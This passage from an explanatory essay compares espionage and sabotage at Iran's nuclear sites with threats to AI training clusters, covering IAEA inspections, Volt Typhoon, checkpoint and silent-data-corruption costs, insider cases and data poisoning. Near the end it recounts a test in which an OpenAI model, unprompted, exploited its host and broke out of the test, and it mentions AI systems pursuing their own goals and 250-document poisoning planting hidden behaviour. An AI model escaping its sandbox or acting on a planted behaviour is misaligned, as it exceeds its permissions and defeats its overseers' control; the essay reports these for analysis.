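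Despite these losses, inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants in June 2025. They were at Fordow on 10 June and at the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, the treaty that requires it to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check it. The same day, Iran told the agency that it planned a new enrichment plant at Esfahan. The inspectors arranged to see it on 13 June but cancelled when Israel attacked that day. A year later the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was.

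The agency itself first stopped the inspections for safety reasons and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation until the Supreme National Security Council decided that Iran's conditions had been met. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He had also said repeatedly that no one should ever attack a nuclear facility.

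Iran then let inspectors return to some undamaged sites, and in September 2025 its foreign minister signed an agreement with Grossi in Cairo on procedures for inspecting the others. Ten weeks later, on 20 November, the IAEA's board called for Iran's full compliance, by 19 votes to three with 12 abstentions, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran declared the agreement terminated the same day. Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, argued on Iran's behalf that the American and Israeli attacks had caused the situation.

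In February 2026 the IAEA noticed regular traffic at the entrance to the Esfahan tunnels and asked to inspect them. Iran replied that it could not carry out normal safeguards while the threats continued. Grossi attended indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva on 26 February to advise on verification, and the bombing resumed two days later.

Diplomacy since then has not reopened the bombed plants to inspectors. In June, Grossi expected visits under an interim agreement to end the war, but Tehran said inspectors would have to wait for a final deal, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). In August, Eslami demanded a protocol for inspecting sites in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). On 13 November, the IAEA asked Iran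 for "incremental steps" towards access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant in the quarter before that November meeting. The June 2025 strikes did not hit 13 of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities. Three of those 13 are the Bushehr units, so the agency did not inspect the other ten that quarter.

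### When an inspection looks like reconnaissance

On 15 November Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said the IAEA probably wanted to visit the bombed sites to find out how well American weapons had worked. Khaleej Times' *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026) reports no evidence for this claim. The four Western powers say there is no technical obstacle to the visits and inspectors have long been ready to return.

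But Gharibabadi was right that an inspection would show the attackers how well their bombs had worked. To account for Iran's uranium and centrifuges, inspectors have to record what survived and where it is, which an air force also wants to know before it attacks again. After Stuxnet, too, the best public figures for the damage came from the IAEA's counts. Anyone could read them in the agency's reports, so no inspector had to leak them.

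The location of the enriched uranium raises the same problem. The Institute for Science and International Security complained that the IAEA's report of June 2026 gave much less detail about where the uranium is than Grossi had given in interviews. Governments trying to prevent a bomb need that detail. Iran, which expected more air strikes, could reasonably fear that publishing it would give its enemies a list of targets. In November the US military offered a reward of $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, which must have made Iran warier of anyone whose job is to collect such information.

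Besides acting out of fear, Iran wants Washington to lift sanctions and release frozen assets, and inspections are one of the few things it can withhold. Its envoy says that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). That is fair for the enrichment plants, where inspectors worked until two days before the first bombs, but less so for the centrifuge workshops, which Iran had closed to them in 2021.

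Covert sabotage alone did not end the inspections. Iran accepted close monitoring three years after Abbasi's accusation, when it could expect sanctions relief in return, and it let the cameras back into Karaj within six months. But after open attacks by two members of the IAEA, Iran shut the agency out of nearly everything. The United States now cannot confirm what became of the uranium it went to war over, and Britain, France and Germany also lost the inspectors' reports, though they had not bombed Iran in June 2025.

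## Why states now read espionage as preparation for attack

Iran's suspicion of inspectors is part of a wider problem. A foreign service has to get in, learn how a plant works and stay hidden whether it wants to copy the plans or wreck the plant. An owner who catches an intruder may be unable to tell whether the intruder came to spy or to sabotage until something breaks. If the first Dutch account is right, the same man did both at Natanz.

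It can be hard to tell what malware is for, even from its code. Analysts at first took Stuxnet for a spying tool, and three weeks passed before Symantec corrected them. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), an article about a possible crisis between the United States and China, argues that a network's operator often can't distinguish espionage from the groundwork for an attack. In such a crisis, a government might have much less than three weeks to decide which one it faces.

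### Buchanan's argument

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan explains how this could lead two states into a conflict neither wants. He starts from an older idea, the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm too.

He argues first that a state that wants to do serious damage to a particular network usually has to break into it beforehand, study it and sometimes test its code on a replica. The resulting weapon is hard to use against any other target. An army can build its missiles at home and send them abroad when war comes, but a state planning a cyberattack has to begin the intrusion early, even if it wants the weapon only as a deterrent or for a war it hopes to avoid. Its rival may then discover the intrusion in peacetime, conclude that an attack is coming, and strike first.

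States also break into networks to defend themselves. The NSA broke into computers that Chinese hackers were using and learned who their past victims were, whom they planned to attack next and what tools they had. If the Chinese had found the NSA there, they could not have been sure it was there only to protect American networks.

Buchanan argues that any intrusion into an important network is threatening, whatever its purpose. He cites Stuxnet and the 2015 blackout in Ukraine to show what an intruder can do after careful preparation. Cruder damage takes less preparation. The attackers who wiped computers at the oil company Aramco and at Sony needed no more access than a defensive intrusion would, so an intruder who came to spy could decide to wipe computers too. An intruder can also do damage by mistake. Buchanan told Defense One (2017) that, according to Edward Snowden, a bungled spying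 operation caused an internet outage across Syria in 2012.

### Reading an intruder's intent

The argument is weaker the more the victim can learn about the intruder's purpose, and there are often clues. The target is one, since the pumps of a small water company hold few secrets compared with a foreign ministry's email, and an intruder there is probably not a spy. The intruder's tools are another. A program that changes a controller's instructions does more than spying requires. A government can also consider what the intruder has done elsewhere.

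All of these clues would have been weak at Natanz before the attack. The plant was an obvious target for spies as well as saboteurs. The beacon that mapped its controls was only a spying tool, and the attackers sent the destructive code later. Iran could have learned little from the past conduct of the United States and Israel, because nobody was known to have attacked a plant this way before, though Iran and everyone else now have Stuxnet as a precedent.

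The intruder may also not have decided what to do with its access. The AIVD may never have known exactly how the CIA and Mossad would use the access it got for them. If Iran had caught the AIVD's agent early and got the truth out of him, he might have described a spying mission.

The other main objection is that the predicted escalation seldom happens. The political scientist Joshua Rovner, drawing on research with Tyler Moore, argued that states use cyber weapons openly and suffer little in return. Buchanan (2017) rejected that conclusion in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*. After Stuxnet, Iran arrested suspected spies and expanded its cyber forces but did not go to war over it, which is closer to what Rovner describes. Buchanan's worst case, however, is an intrusion discovered during a crisis between major powers, and there have been few chances to observe one.

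### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 the United States and its allies disclosed that a Chinese state hacking group, which they call Volt Typhoon, had broken into American infrastructure. In a joint warning with allies the following February, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American agency for infrastructure security, judged "with high confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war. The Australian Cyber Security Centre reproduces the warning in *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*.

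The agencies based this judgment partly on the victims, which were mainly communications, energy, transport and water companies, some of them small. Several were in Guam, where the United States has a large military base. The group also behaved unusually for spies. Inside the networks, it explored, stole passwords and did little else. It returned over several years to steal the passwords again, apparently to make sure it could still get in, and it had kept access to some networks for at least five years. In one confirmed case, it reached a control system and could have moved to a second. The agencies warned that such access could allow the group to interfere with the cooling of server rooms or with energy and water controls.

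The group's tools revealed much less about its purpose. Once inside a network, it rarely used malware and relied on stolen passwords and the administrative programs already installed, which would be as useful to a spy as to a saboteur. The American judgement was therefore an inference from the group's targets and behaviour. It is persuasive because few intelligence services would spend five years guarding their access to networks from which they took almost nothing.

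The American transport security agency (TSA, 2024) described this as part of a strategic shift in Chinese activity from espionage to preparation for disruption. The preparation was for a possible conflict, as in Buchanan's first step. But Washington's known response was restrained. The FBI disrupted a network of hijacked routers that the group used, and the agencies told companies how to find the intruders.

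Officials and private analysts have since disagreed about how well this worked. TechRadar's *NSA says Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure* quotes Kristina Walter of the NSA as saying in July 2025 that the hackers "really failed" to stay hidden. But the industrial security company Dragos reported in February 2026 that a group it considers closely related to Volt Typhoon had continued to enter American electricity, oil and gas companies throughout 2025. According to SoylentNews, its chief executive, Robert M. Lee, said the hackers had got inside the control loop, the system that manages a utility's physical processes. He said what they took was useful only for disruption or destruction. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the threat being taken seriously, but it also sees inside its customers' plants.

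Dragos described a second group, Azurite, that copied network diagrams, alarm data and details of industrial processes from engineers' computers. Stuxnet's makers needed the same kinds of information. Dragos thinks Azurite collected the data to develop future attacks, though the group's victims include manufacturers and car makers, whose process data could also be valuable to a competitor.

The latest findings make Volt Typhoon look more like a spying operation than it did in 2024. In October 2026 the telecommunications company Lumen described Silent Train, a constantly changing chain of hijacked devices that the group had used for about three years to hide its most sensitive intrusions. Lumen said the group used it to steal data, among other things, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). The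 2024 warning had cited the lack of data theft, apart from passwords, as a sign that the group was not spying. The data Lumen mentioned may also be mostly passwords and keys, so the two accounts do not necessarily conflict.

The new list of victims could also fit either spying or preparation for attack. Most were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026), and any spy would want to read their files. Lumen noticed that victims were concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas, and interpreted this as preparation to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific. Its lead researcher warned that the observations did not cover all of the group's activity. The group may well be doing both, and access gained for one purpose would serve the other.

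American authorities do not treat every Chinese intrusion as preparation for sabotage. In August 2026 they exposed a group called QTFY that had broken into the Energy Department and the Federal Reserve and targeted utilities and hospitals. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* reports the case as espionage, although some of the victims were the kind Volt Typhoon chose. Two months later Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said more broadly that actors linked to Beijing were embedding themselves in infrastructure "with the aim of disrupting critical functions at a future time of their choosing", according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*.

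### China's accusation

China rejects such charges and makes the same charge against the United States. Feng (2026), in *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks*, quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian responding to a question about QTFY. Lin said the American statement "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong", then accused the NSA of putting in place the means to disrupt China's National Time Service Center in preparation for large-scale destructive operations.

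China's National Time Service Center, in Xi'an, keeps the country's official time. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security first accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of attacking it. *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025) relays the ministry's claims that the attacks began in 2022 and that such an attack could cause power cuts, financial disruption and failed space launches. The ministry said it had evidence but included none in the post announcing the case, on which the Associated Press based *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025).

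China's national computer emergency team did publish a technical report. According to Efficient Ops's *NSA‑Backed Attack on China’s Time‑keeping Center*, it named several malicious programs and said the attackers had installed an early version of one between August 2023 and March 2024. That was more detail than China had usually given. Infosecurity Magazine's *China Targets US Hacking Ops in Media Offensive* reported in 2024 that a SentinelOne analyst had found little technical evidence in earlier Chinese accusations. The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* notes that Western commentators see the accusations as attempts to deflect criticism of China's own hacking.

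If the technical report is accurate, it is evidence of an intrusion but much weaker evidence of planned sabotage, because the programs it describes stole data, maintained access and moved between computers, all of which spies do too. China infers the purpose from the target, as the United States partly did with Volt Typhoon. The American case is stronger because it also rests on years of behaviour in many networks, which the agencies that investigated the break-ins described in detail. A time centre that serves national security users is also a more plausible target for ordinary spying than a small water company.

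### Why satellites are different

Governments have agreed to tolerate some spying on their weapons. In the 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the satellites and other intelligence systems that the other used to check compliance, known as national technical means. They also promised not to deliberately hide things from those systems. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't damage it, so the silo's owner has little reason to fear the satellite itself, although the pictures can help an air force choose its targets.

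A network intrusion is much harder to protect in this way. An intruder who can read a controller's program can often change it too. A promise not to interfere would oblige a plant's security staff to leave unidentified foreign code running and trust that it only observed. An agent on site poses the same problem, because he can bring in something harmful on his next visit. The 1972 promise also covered only means consistent with international law, and whether that law permits secret intrusions into another state's facilities is disputed.

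Extending the protection would therefore require proof that a device or program could do nothing but observe. The host would want to examine it, which would make it an agreed instrument rather than a secret one. The superpowers similarly agreed to inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which covered mobile missiles that satellites could easily miss. The Americans devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

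### What inspection gives away

The INF negotiators were dealing with a problem that Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider the main obstacle to arms control. A state has to show enough to prove that it is keeping an agreement, but what it shows may help the other side attack it. In their model one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. The first state will not cheat if

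δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, W is what the state could expect from a conflict once armed, V is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and k is the cost of the effort. The discount factor δ is less than one. The left side is the expected penalty. S is the value the two sides gain by avoiding an arms race or a war. A state that cheats loses its share of S if the new weapon appears or if monitors detect the effort first, which they do with probability τ.

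This sets a minimum for τ, the level of inspection, and the minimum rises if a state could arm quickly or gain a great deal by arming. There is also a maximum, because more intrusive inspection may improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war, and beyond some point that state would rather attack than keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides.

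Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq after 1991. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons, inspectors needed to enter the palaces where he lived and question the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq obstructed the inspectors although it no longer had the weapons, and Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

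In Coe and Vaynman's theory, the problem disappears when a state can check compliance without the other's help. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections because spies and newspapers could hardly miss a battleship under construction. Satellites later made missile silos similarly hard to hide. They argue that satellites made SALT I possible after a similar American proposal had failed in 1964.

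### Testing the argument on Natanz

Coe and Vaynman briefly apply their theory to the 2015 agreement with Iran. They consider monitoring the centrifuge plants a low risk for Iran because it would reveal little else of military value, whereas inspectors at military bases might gather useful targeting information.

Stuxnet supports states that read espionage as preparation for covert sabotage. The attackers needed details of the plant's controls. The IAEA could count centrifuges and measure uranium without learning those details, so inspection could reveal what the plant produced without revealing how to break it.

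The June 2025 attacks made inspections riskier for Iran, even though the inspectors' task was much the same. An inspector's account of what survived, and where it is, could also guide the next air strike. Before the attacks, inspections probably revealed little that would help plan a strike, since the locations of Iran's main plants were well known. Iran is an imperfect test of the theory, however, because it also withholds access to get sanctions lifted.

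An independent inspectorate might solve the problem if it reported only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust it, and that the United States reportedly penetrated the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq. Iran showed the same distrust when it made its unproven accusation about the cameras at Karaj.

Natanz also exposes a weakness in the theory. Coe and Vaynman associate the danger with openness, and treat recruiting spies and intercepting communications as ways to check an agreement without inspectors. That was reasonable for warships, because a spy could count hulls from outside the shipyard. As far as anyone has shown, the inspectors who openly visited Natanz gave the attackers nothing they needed for Stuxnet, but an agent who entered under false pretenses helped bring in the code. A state that refuses inspectors may only encourage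 its rivals to rely more on such agents.

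## Whether an AI training cluster can be sabotaged as Natanz was

Training an AI model resembles enriching uranium in that thousands of identical machines run for months to make one valuable product, and a rival could gain a lot by slowing them down. The Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal assumes that states could sabotage each other's training clusters. But clusters fail and recover differently from centrifuges, so a method that worked at Natanz might achieve little against a cluster.

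A training cluster consists of thousands of linked AI chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), with their power supply and cooling. The model they train is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which the chips improve in small steps. In each step, the chips process different pieces of text, work out how each parameter should change, then combine their answers and update the model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a normal step on Meta's largest clusters takes about 20 seconds. In most large systems, all the chips have to finish a step before any can start the next, so one broken chip stops the run and one slow chip slows it down. Engineers therefore regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from which they can restart.

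A saboteur could stop a training run, damage the equipment or corrupt the model. If the run merely stops, the company loses the work done since the last checkpoint. If equipment breaks, it also has to wait for repairs. If someone corrupts the model, training continues and the company keeps paying for work that may be worthless. Stuxnet damaged equipment, whereas fast16 falsified the results of weapons simulations.

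### Chips and centrifuges

| | Natanz | Training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Spare parts | Thousands of spare or idle centrifuges; smuggled steel and frequency converters | A few spare servers; waits of years for some electrical equipment |
| Fragility | Rotors broke after small changes in speed or pressure | Chips usually survive a crash; power and cooling equipment is more exposed |
| Industrial controllers | Ran the centrifuges and their protection system | Run the power and cooling, but not the training |
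| Network | Air gap | Links to storage, monitoring and developers' computers |
| People with access | Plant staff and contractors | Staff of several companies, including anyone who can change the code |
| Signs of wrong output | False readings could mislead operators for months | Engineers see the training error at every step, but can miss a subtle fault |

The chips are hard to break remotely. They have no moving parts, and a chip that overheats normally slows down or switches itself off. At Natanz, the controllers set the speed of the centrifuge rotors, so altered instructions could destroy the rotors. An attacker who took over a cluster's cooling could stop a training run, and perhaps damage equipment, but could not corrupt the model that way.

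Power and cooling are large targets, though. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* puts the Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana at an estimated 751 megawatts. Racks of AI chips draw between 30 and 250 kilowatts each, and any rack above 100 needs liquid cooling. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025), brothers whose firm Gladstone AI advises the US government, consider the controllers for power and cooling equipment an underrated weakness. They also worry about the small management chips on server boards, most of which come from one Taiwanese supplier, and about Chinese parts in electrical transformers.

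Operators can replace chips and servers quickly as long as only a few fail. The cluster described in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) had 63 servers with 504 chips. Its main training job needed 60 of the servers, so it could not start with four out of use. Once, someone replaced hardware without renewing the software licences, and attempts to restart failed for hours. Larger equipment is harder to replace because, according to Harris and Harris, many critical components have waiting lists of several years. Iran could replace a thousand centrifuges within months because it made them itself.

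More people also have access to a cluster than had access to Natanz. Five organisations ran the cluster Lablup studied: a telecoms company, a model developer, a chip maker, a storage supplier and Lablup itself, which provided the scheduling software. Dutch intelligence needed an agent with a convincing cover to reach the controls at Natanz, whereas many people can change what a cluster does as part of their ordinary work, without entering the building.

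An intruder with a live connection to a cluster could also watch what a change did and correct it, which Stuxnet's makers could not do.

### What a crash costs and what corruption costs

Lablup measured how much time ordinary crashes wasted over 55 days. During the main phase, the team saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours. Across 23 abnormal stops, it lost an average of 0.98 hours of training per stop, and reloading took another 33 minutes. A crash therefore wasted about an hour and a half if the job restarted at once, but it usually didn't. The median interruption lasted 1.9 hours when software restarted the job successfully and 3.3 hours when people restarted it by hand.

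A standard formula helps operators decide how often to save. The share of training time they lose is roughly

δ/T + T/2M

where T is the time between checkpoints, δ the time needed to save one and M the average time between failures. The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost in crashes, on average half an interval each time. At Lablup, saving took 18 seconds and failures came every 56.2 hours, which gives a loss of 2.2 percent. If a saboteur had doubled the number of crashes, the loss would have risen to about 4.2 percent. The operators could then have cut it to 1.9 percent by saving every 32 minutes, although reloading would have cost another two percent. On a cluster of this size, causing crashes is a poor way to delay a run.

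Corruption can cost far more. Suppose that something begins to falsify the calculations on day 20 of a run, and the engineers find out on day 60. They have to return to the checkpoint from day 20, so they lose 40 days of work. At Lablup's rates, a saboteur would have to cause somewhere between 200 and 600 crashes to waste as much time. The loss in days is

L = (D − C) + S

where D is the day the engineers discover the corruption, C the day of the last checkpoint they know to be clean and S the time they spend finding and removing the cause.

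The loss depends mostly on how long the corruption goes undetected. If the engineers had run a weekly test that could detect it, they would have lost about a week. They also need to know when the corruption began, because otherwise they may have to start over and lose all 60 days. Spending ten days searching for the cause would raise the original loss from 40 days to 50.

The engineers also need to have kept the old checkpoints. Each one on Lablup's cluster took up about 1.3 terabytes, so all those from the 40 days would fill about 560 terabytes. The storage system could hold 2,252 terabytes, so it could have kept them all, and easily one a day. A larger model's checkpoints take up more space, so a company might be tempted to delete the ones it would need most after an integrity attack.

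The example also assumes that the corruption ruined everything after day 20. If the errors were small enough, the engineers could keep the model and lose only the time spent checking it.

### How often clusters fail on their own

Crashes were already common when Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024. Over 54 days on 16,384 chips, the training had 419 unexpected interruptions, or nearly eight a day. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that hardware caused 78 percent of them, but that Meta still used more than 90 percent of the time for training.

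Later systems lost less time. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, trained a model on 9,600 chips for three months and spent up to 97 percent of that time on productive training. Its system keeps tested spare servers ready and can save a checkpoint after every step with less than 0.9 percent overhead, according to Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*. Salpekar and colleagues report 95 to 97 percent productive time for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips.

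Much larger clusters are less able to absorb extra failures. With 100,000 chips, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole cluster takes up to ten minutes, which leaves only 44 percent of the time for training. A saboteur who doubled the failure rate would leave almost no time for training. Meta's solution is to divide the chips into groups and restart only the affected group while the others keep training. This cuts the stoppage to three minutes and raises the share of time spent training to 80 percent. Even with twice as many failures, the cluster could still train for about two thirds of the time.

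These figures mostly cover failures that somebody noticed at once. A chip can also give a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Since the chips combine their results at every step, one chip's mistake can spread to the whole model. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini training. In the newer Meta job, numerical faults, including silent corruption, caused 37 of 678 interruptions. That is a larger share than in 2024, but the category is broader, so the problem may not have become more common.

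Such faults take much longer to trace than crashes. Meta's engineers took several hours to several days to find the machines responsible. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped to enormous values. ByteDance's engineers once tested for more than eight hours to identify faulty chips, because the errors appeared only with certain types of data and not every time.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied what the errors do to a model. They obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests because of silent errors, paired each with a healthy one, and trained the same model on both. The two copies had similar training error, but their parameters drifted apart. In any single step, the mistakes were at most about five percent of the size of the correct update. The researchers also gave existing models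 further training for particular tasks. On most of the faulty servers, the results were about as good as on a healthy one. On some, the training error suddenly jumped, and in a few cases this ruined the model.

These results suggest that random errors are a poor way to sabotage training, because small ones often do little harm and large ones show up in the figures that engineers watch. A saboteur who understood the training method could choose changes that did more harm. The experiments with faulty chips don't show how much harm such a person could do before anyone noticed.

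Researchers are working on faster detection. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that detecting a suspicious update and repeating the latest step could prevent most of the harm in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a detector that caught 71 percent of artificial errors in one small model and 63 percent in another, with one false alarm in 1,628 normal steps. It caught just over 40 percent of errors that affected ten values at a time and about 80 percent of those that affected 100,000. These models are far smaller than the ones a rival state would want to sabotage, but if large models behave similarly, a saboteur would have to choose, as Stuxnet's makers did, between doing more damage and staying hidden.

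### Whether frequent faults hide sabotage

As at Natanz, a saboteur could hope that a few extra failures would go unnoticed. Meta's job had 2.3 interruptions a day per thousand servers. If each server held eight chips, the whole job had about nine a day, and nobody would notice a tenth interruption from the count alone.

Engineers might detect sabotage when they look for the cause of an interruption, because Meta's engineers classified all but seven of the 678 interruptions. Their diagnostic tool collects data from every chip every 5 to 20 seconds. They tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures in smaller jobs, and it identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. Iran's engineers had no comparable tool independent of the infected controllers.

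Natural faults also follow patterns. Bad hardware tends to fail repeatedly. Meta traced its 37 numerical faults to seven machines, and at Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server sat out a training job. Tampering with software that all the servers share would probably spread faults more evenly. Cooling caused only two of Meta's 678 interruptions, so sabotage of the cooling would stand out from ordinary failures.

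Companies built this monitoring to keep training going, though, not to find out who caused a fault. Over three months, ByteDance's system recorded 38,236 failures with clear symptoms and 5,948 without; most of the latter were jobs that hung. When engineers can't quickly find the faulty machine, the system removes a whole group of suspects and resumes training. That saves time, but the engineers may never learn what went wrong. Iran did something similar when it kept replacing broken centrifuges.

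Smaller operators may see even less. At Lablup, error codes identified the machine and the time in only 10 of 21 failures, and staff noticed slow servers only by comparing one session with another. Starting a job on 60 servers took more than eight hours because the way the servers read their files overloaded the storage system. After the five organisations compared their data, the start took less than eight minutes. Sabotage that only slowed training could at first look much like this accidental problem.

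Meta's test for miscalculating chips could also miss sabotage. It runs the same short training job on many servers to find any with a different result. That works if one chip is defective, but if someone had altered the software on all the servers, they would all produce the same wrong result, as computers infected with fast16 did. To detect this, the engineers would have to repeat the job with software from a source the attacker had not reached.

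### An intern at ByteDance

The best-known case of deliberate interference with AI training involved Tian Keyu, a doctoral student whom ByteDance dismissed from an internship in August 2024. That November, the company told staff that he had written and altered code in June and July to attack a research project's training jobs, because he was unhappy with how his team shared its resources. 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬* also relays a report that the results fluctuated and that engineers couldn't find out why.

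According to online rumours, the attack affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost over ten million dollars. am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元* reported that ByteDance called this a gross exaggeration. The company said the interference had hit one research project in its commercial technology team and no official projects or online services. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) reported that it nevertheless sued Tian for eight million yuan, about 1.1 million dollars.

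IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which summarises an interview Tian gave to Bloomberg in October 2026, reports that the court found he had broken his contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (a sixteenth of the amount claimed) and took away all his wages. Tian had earlier denied responsibility and blamed another intern. In the interview, he admitted acting wrongly, but said he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers.

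That would be stopping a run, which is much less serious than corrupting one. In am730's version of the same interview, he admitted to contaminating other people's training because he thought his own project was worth more. A ruling on his contract does not settle which version is right. If ByteDance's account is correct, someone with ordinary access interfered with training for two months at a company very experienced in diagnosing faults.

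Wan and colleagues at ByteDance treat human error as inevitable, and their system can return to an earlier version of the code to see whether a fault disappears. Reverting the code would also undo deliberate tampering introduced by a recent change, even if nobody suspected an attack.

A second case shows how much damage an insider can do without planning to sabotage a model. An engineer named Wang at a Beijing company used an old account to enter a group of servers that his department had been told to leave. He began deleting another department's files, and maintenance staff stopped the deletion only after 17 hours, when 89 terabytes had been destroyed, including training data and models under development. Prosecutors said he wanted to free space for an acquaintance's model. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, according to 星島頭條's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026).

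Neither man needed years of intelligence work, because both had learned the systems by working on them. Wang's case also shows that checkpoints are not a complete safeguard, since someone with enough access can delete saved work along with the current run.

### Damaging a model and turning it

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish model sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They think companies can detect sabotage fairly easily by testing the model's performance. They worry more about subversion, because a model with a hidden behaviour can pass every ordinary test.

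A company that expects a certain score from a model and gets a much lower one will investigate. A small shortfall would be harder to interpret, because the company has never trained that model before and doesn't know exactly how good it should be. The designers of a new weapon had the same difficulty with fast16. AI companies are better placed, since they can compare a large run with smaller ones and test the model throughout training.

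An attacker may not need access to the cluster. Companies collect much of their training data from public sources, which outsiders can contaminate. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed hardly changed with the size of the model. But this is evidence about subversion, and planting a narrow behaviour may be much easier than making a model worse at everything.

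Banerjee and Aarne doubt that states would put large resources into sabotaging AI yet. They see no urgent race between the United States and China to build human-level AI, and they note that earlier state sabotage, such as Stuxnet, targeted weapons programmes or critical infrastructure. They expect this to change as AI becomes important to weapons.

States have already attacked data centres openly in wartime. Iran struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026). The attacks caused regional outages. Iran later threatened the Stargate data centre in the Emirates, a 30-billion-dollar project, but did not attack it. The Amazon attacks show that cheap drones can reach data centres. They provide little evidence about covert sabotage, since Iran did not need to know how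 the servers worked.

### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

AI can now do some of the specialist work that Stuxnet required, such as finding software flaws and understanding unfamiliar code. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* retells an early example from the Harris report. During a test, an OpenAI model had to retrieve a line of text from a program that failed to start. Without being told to, the model searched the network, found a weakness in the machine it was running on, and used that weakness to break out of the test and get the text.

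AI can help defenders interpret code, as it helped the researchers who deciphered fast16. It could also help an attacker understand a control program stolen from a plant. In both cases, AI reduces the work of interpreting material that somebody already has.

AI helps less with facts that exist only inside a facility, such as the valve labels at Natanz. Someone planning a precise attack on a cluster would still need to know which software version it runs and what its engineers consider normal. AI could help a spy search stolen files for those details. The cluster's network connection may matter more, because it lets an attacker look for the details from abroad.

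AI agents also increase the number of insiders. Banerjee and Aarne list AI systems that pursue their own goals among the possible attackers, alongside states, human insiders and terrorists. The creator of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code said AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025. If AI agents can change the code of a training run, an attacker might try to manipulate an agent instead of recruiting an employee. Engineers can record everything an agent does, which is harder with people, but someone or something has to check the records.

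These examples don't establish whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Perrigo that Chinese attackers already had a clear advantage over American AI companies, but he was comparing intelligence services with corporate security teams, not measuring the effect of AI.

### Softer targets or faster recovery

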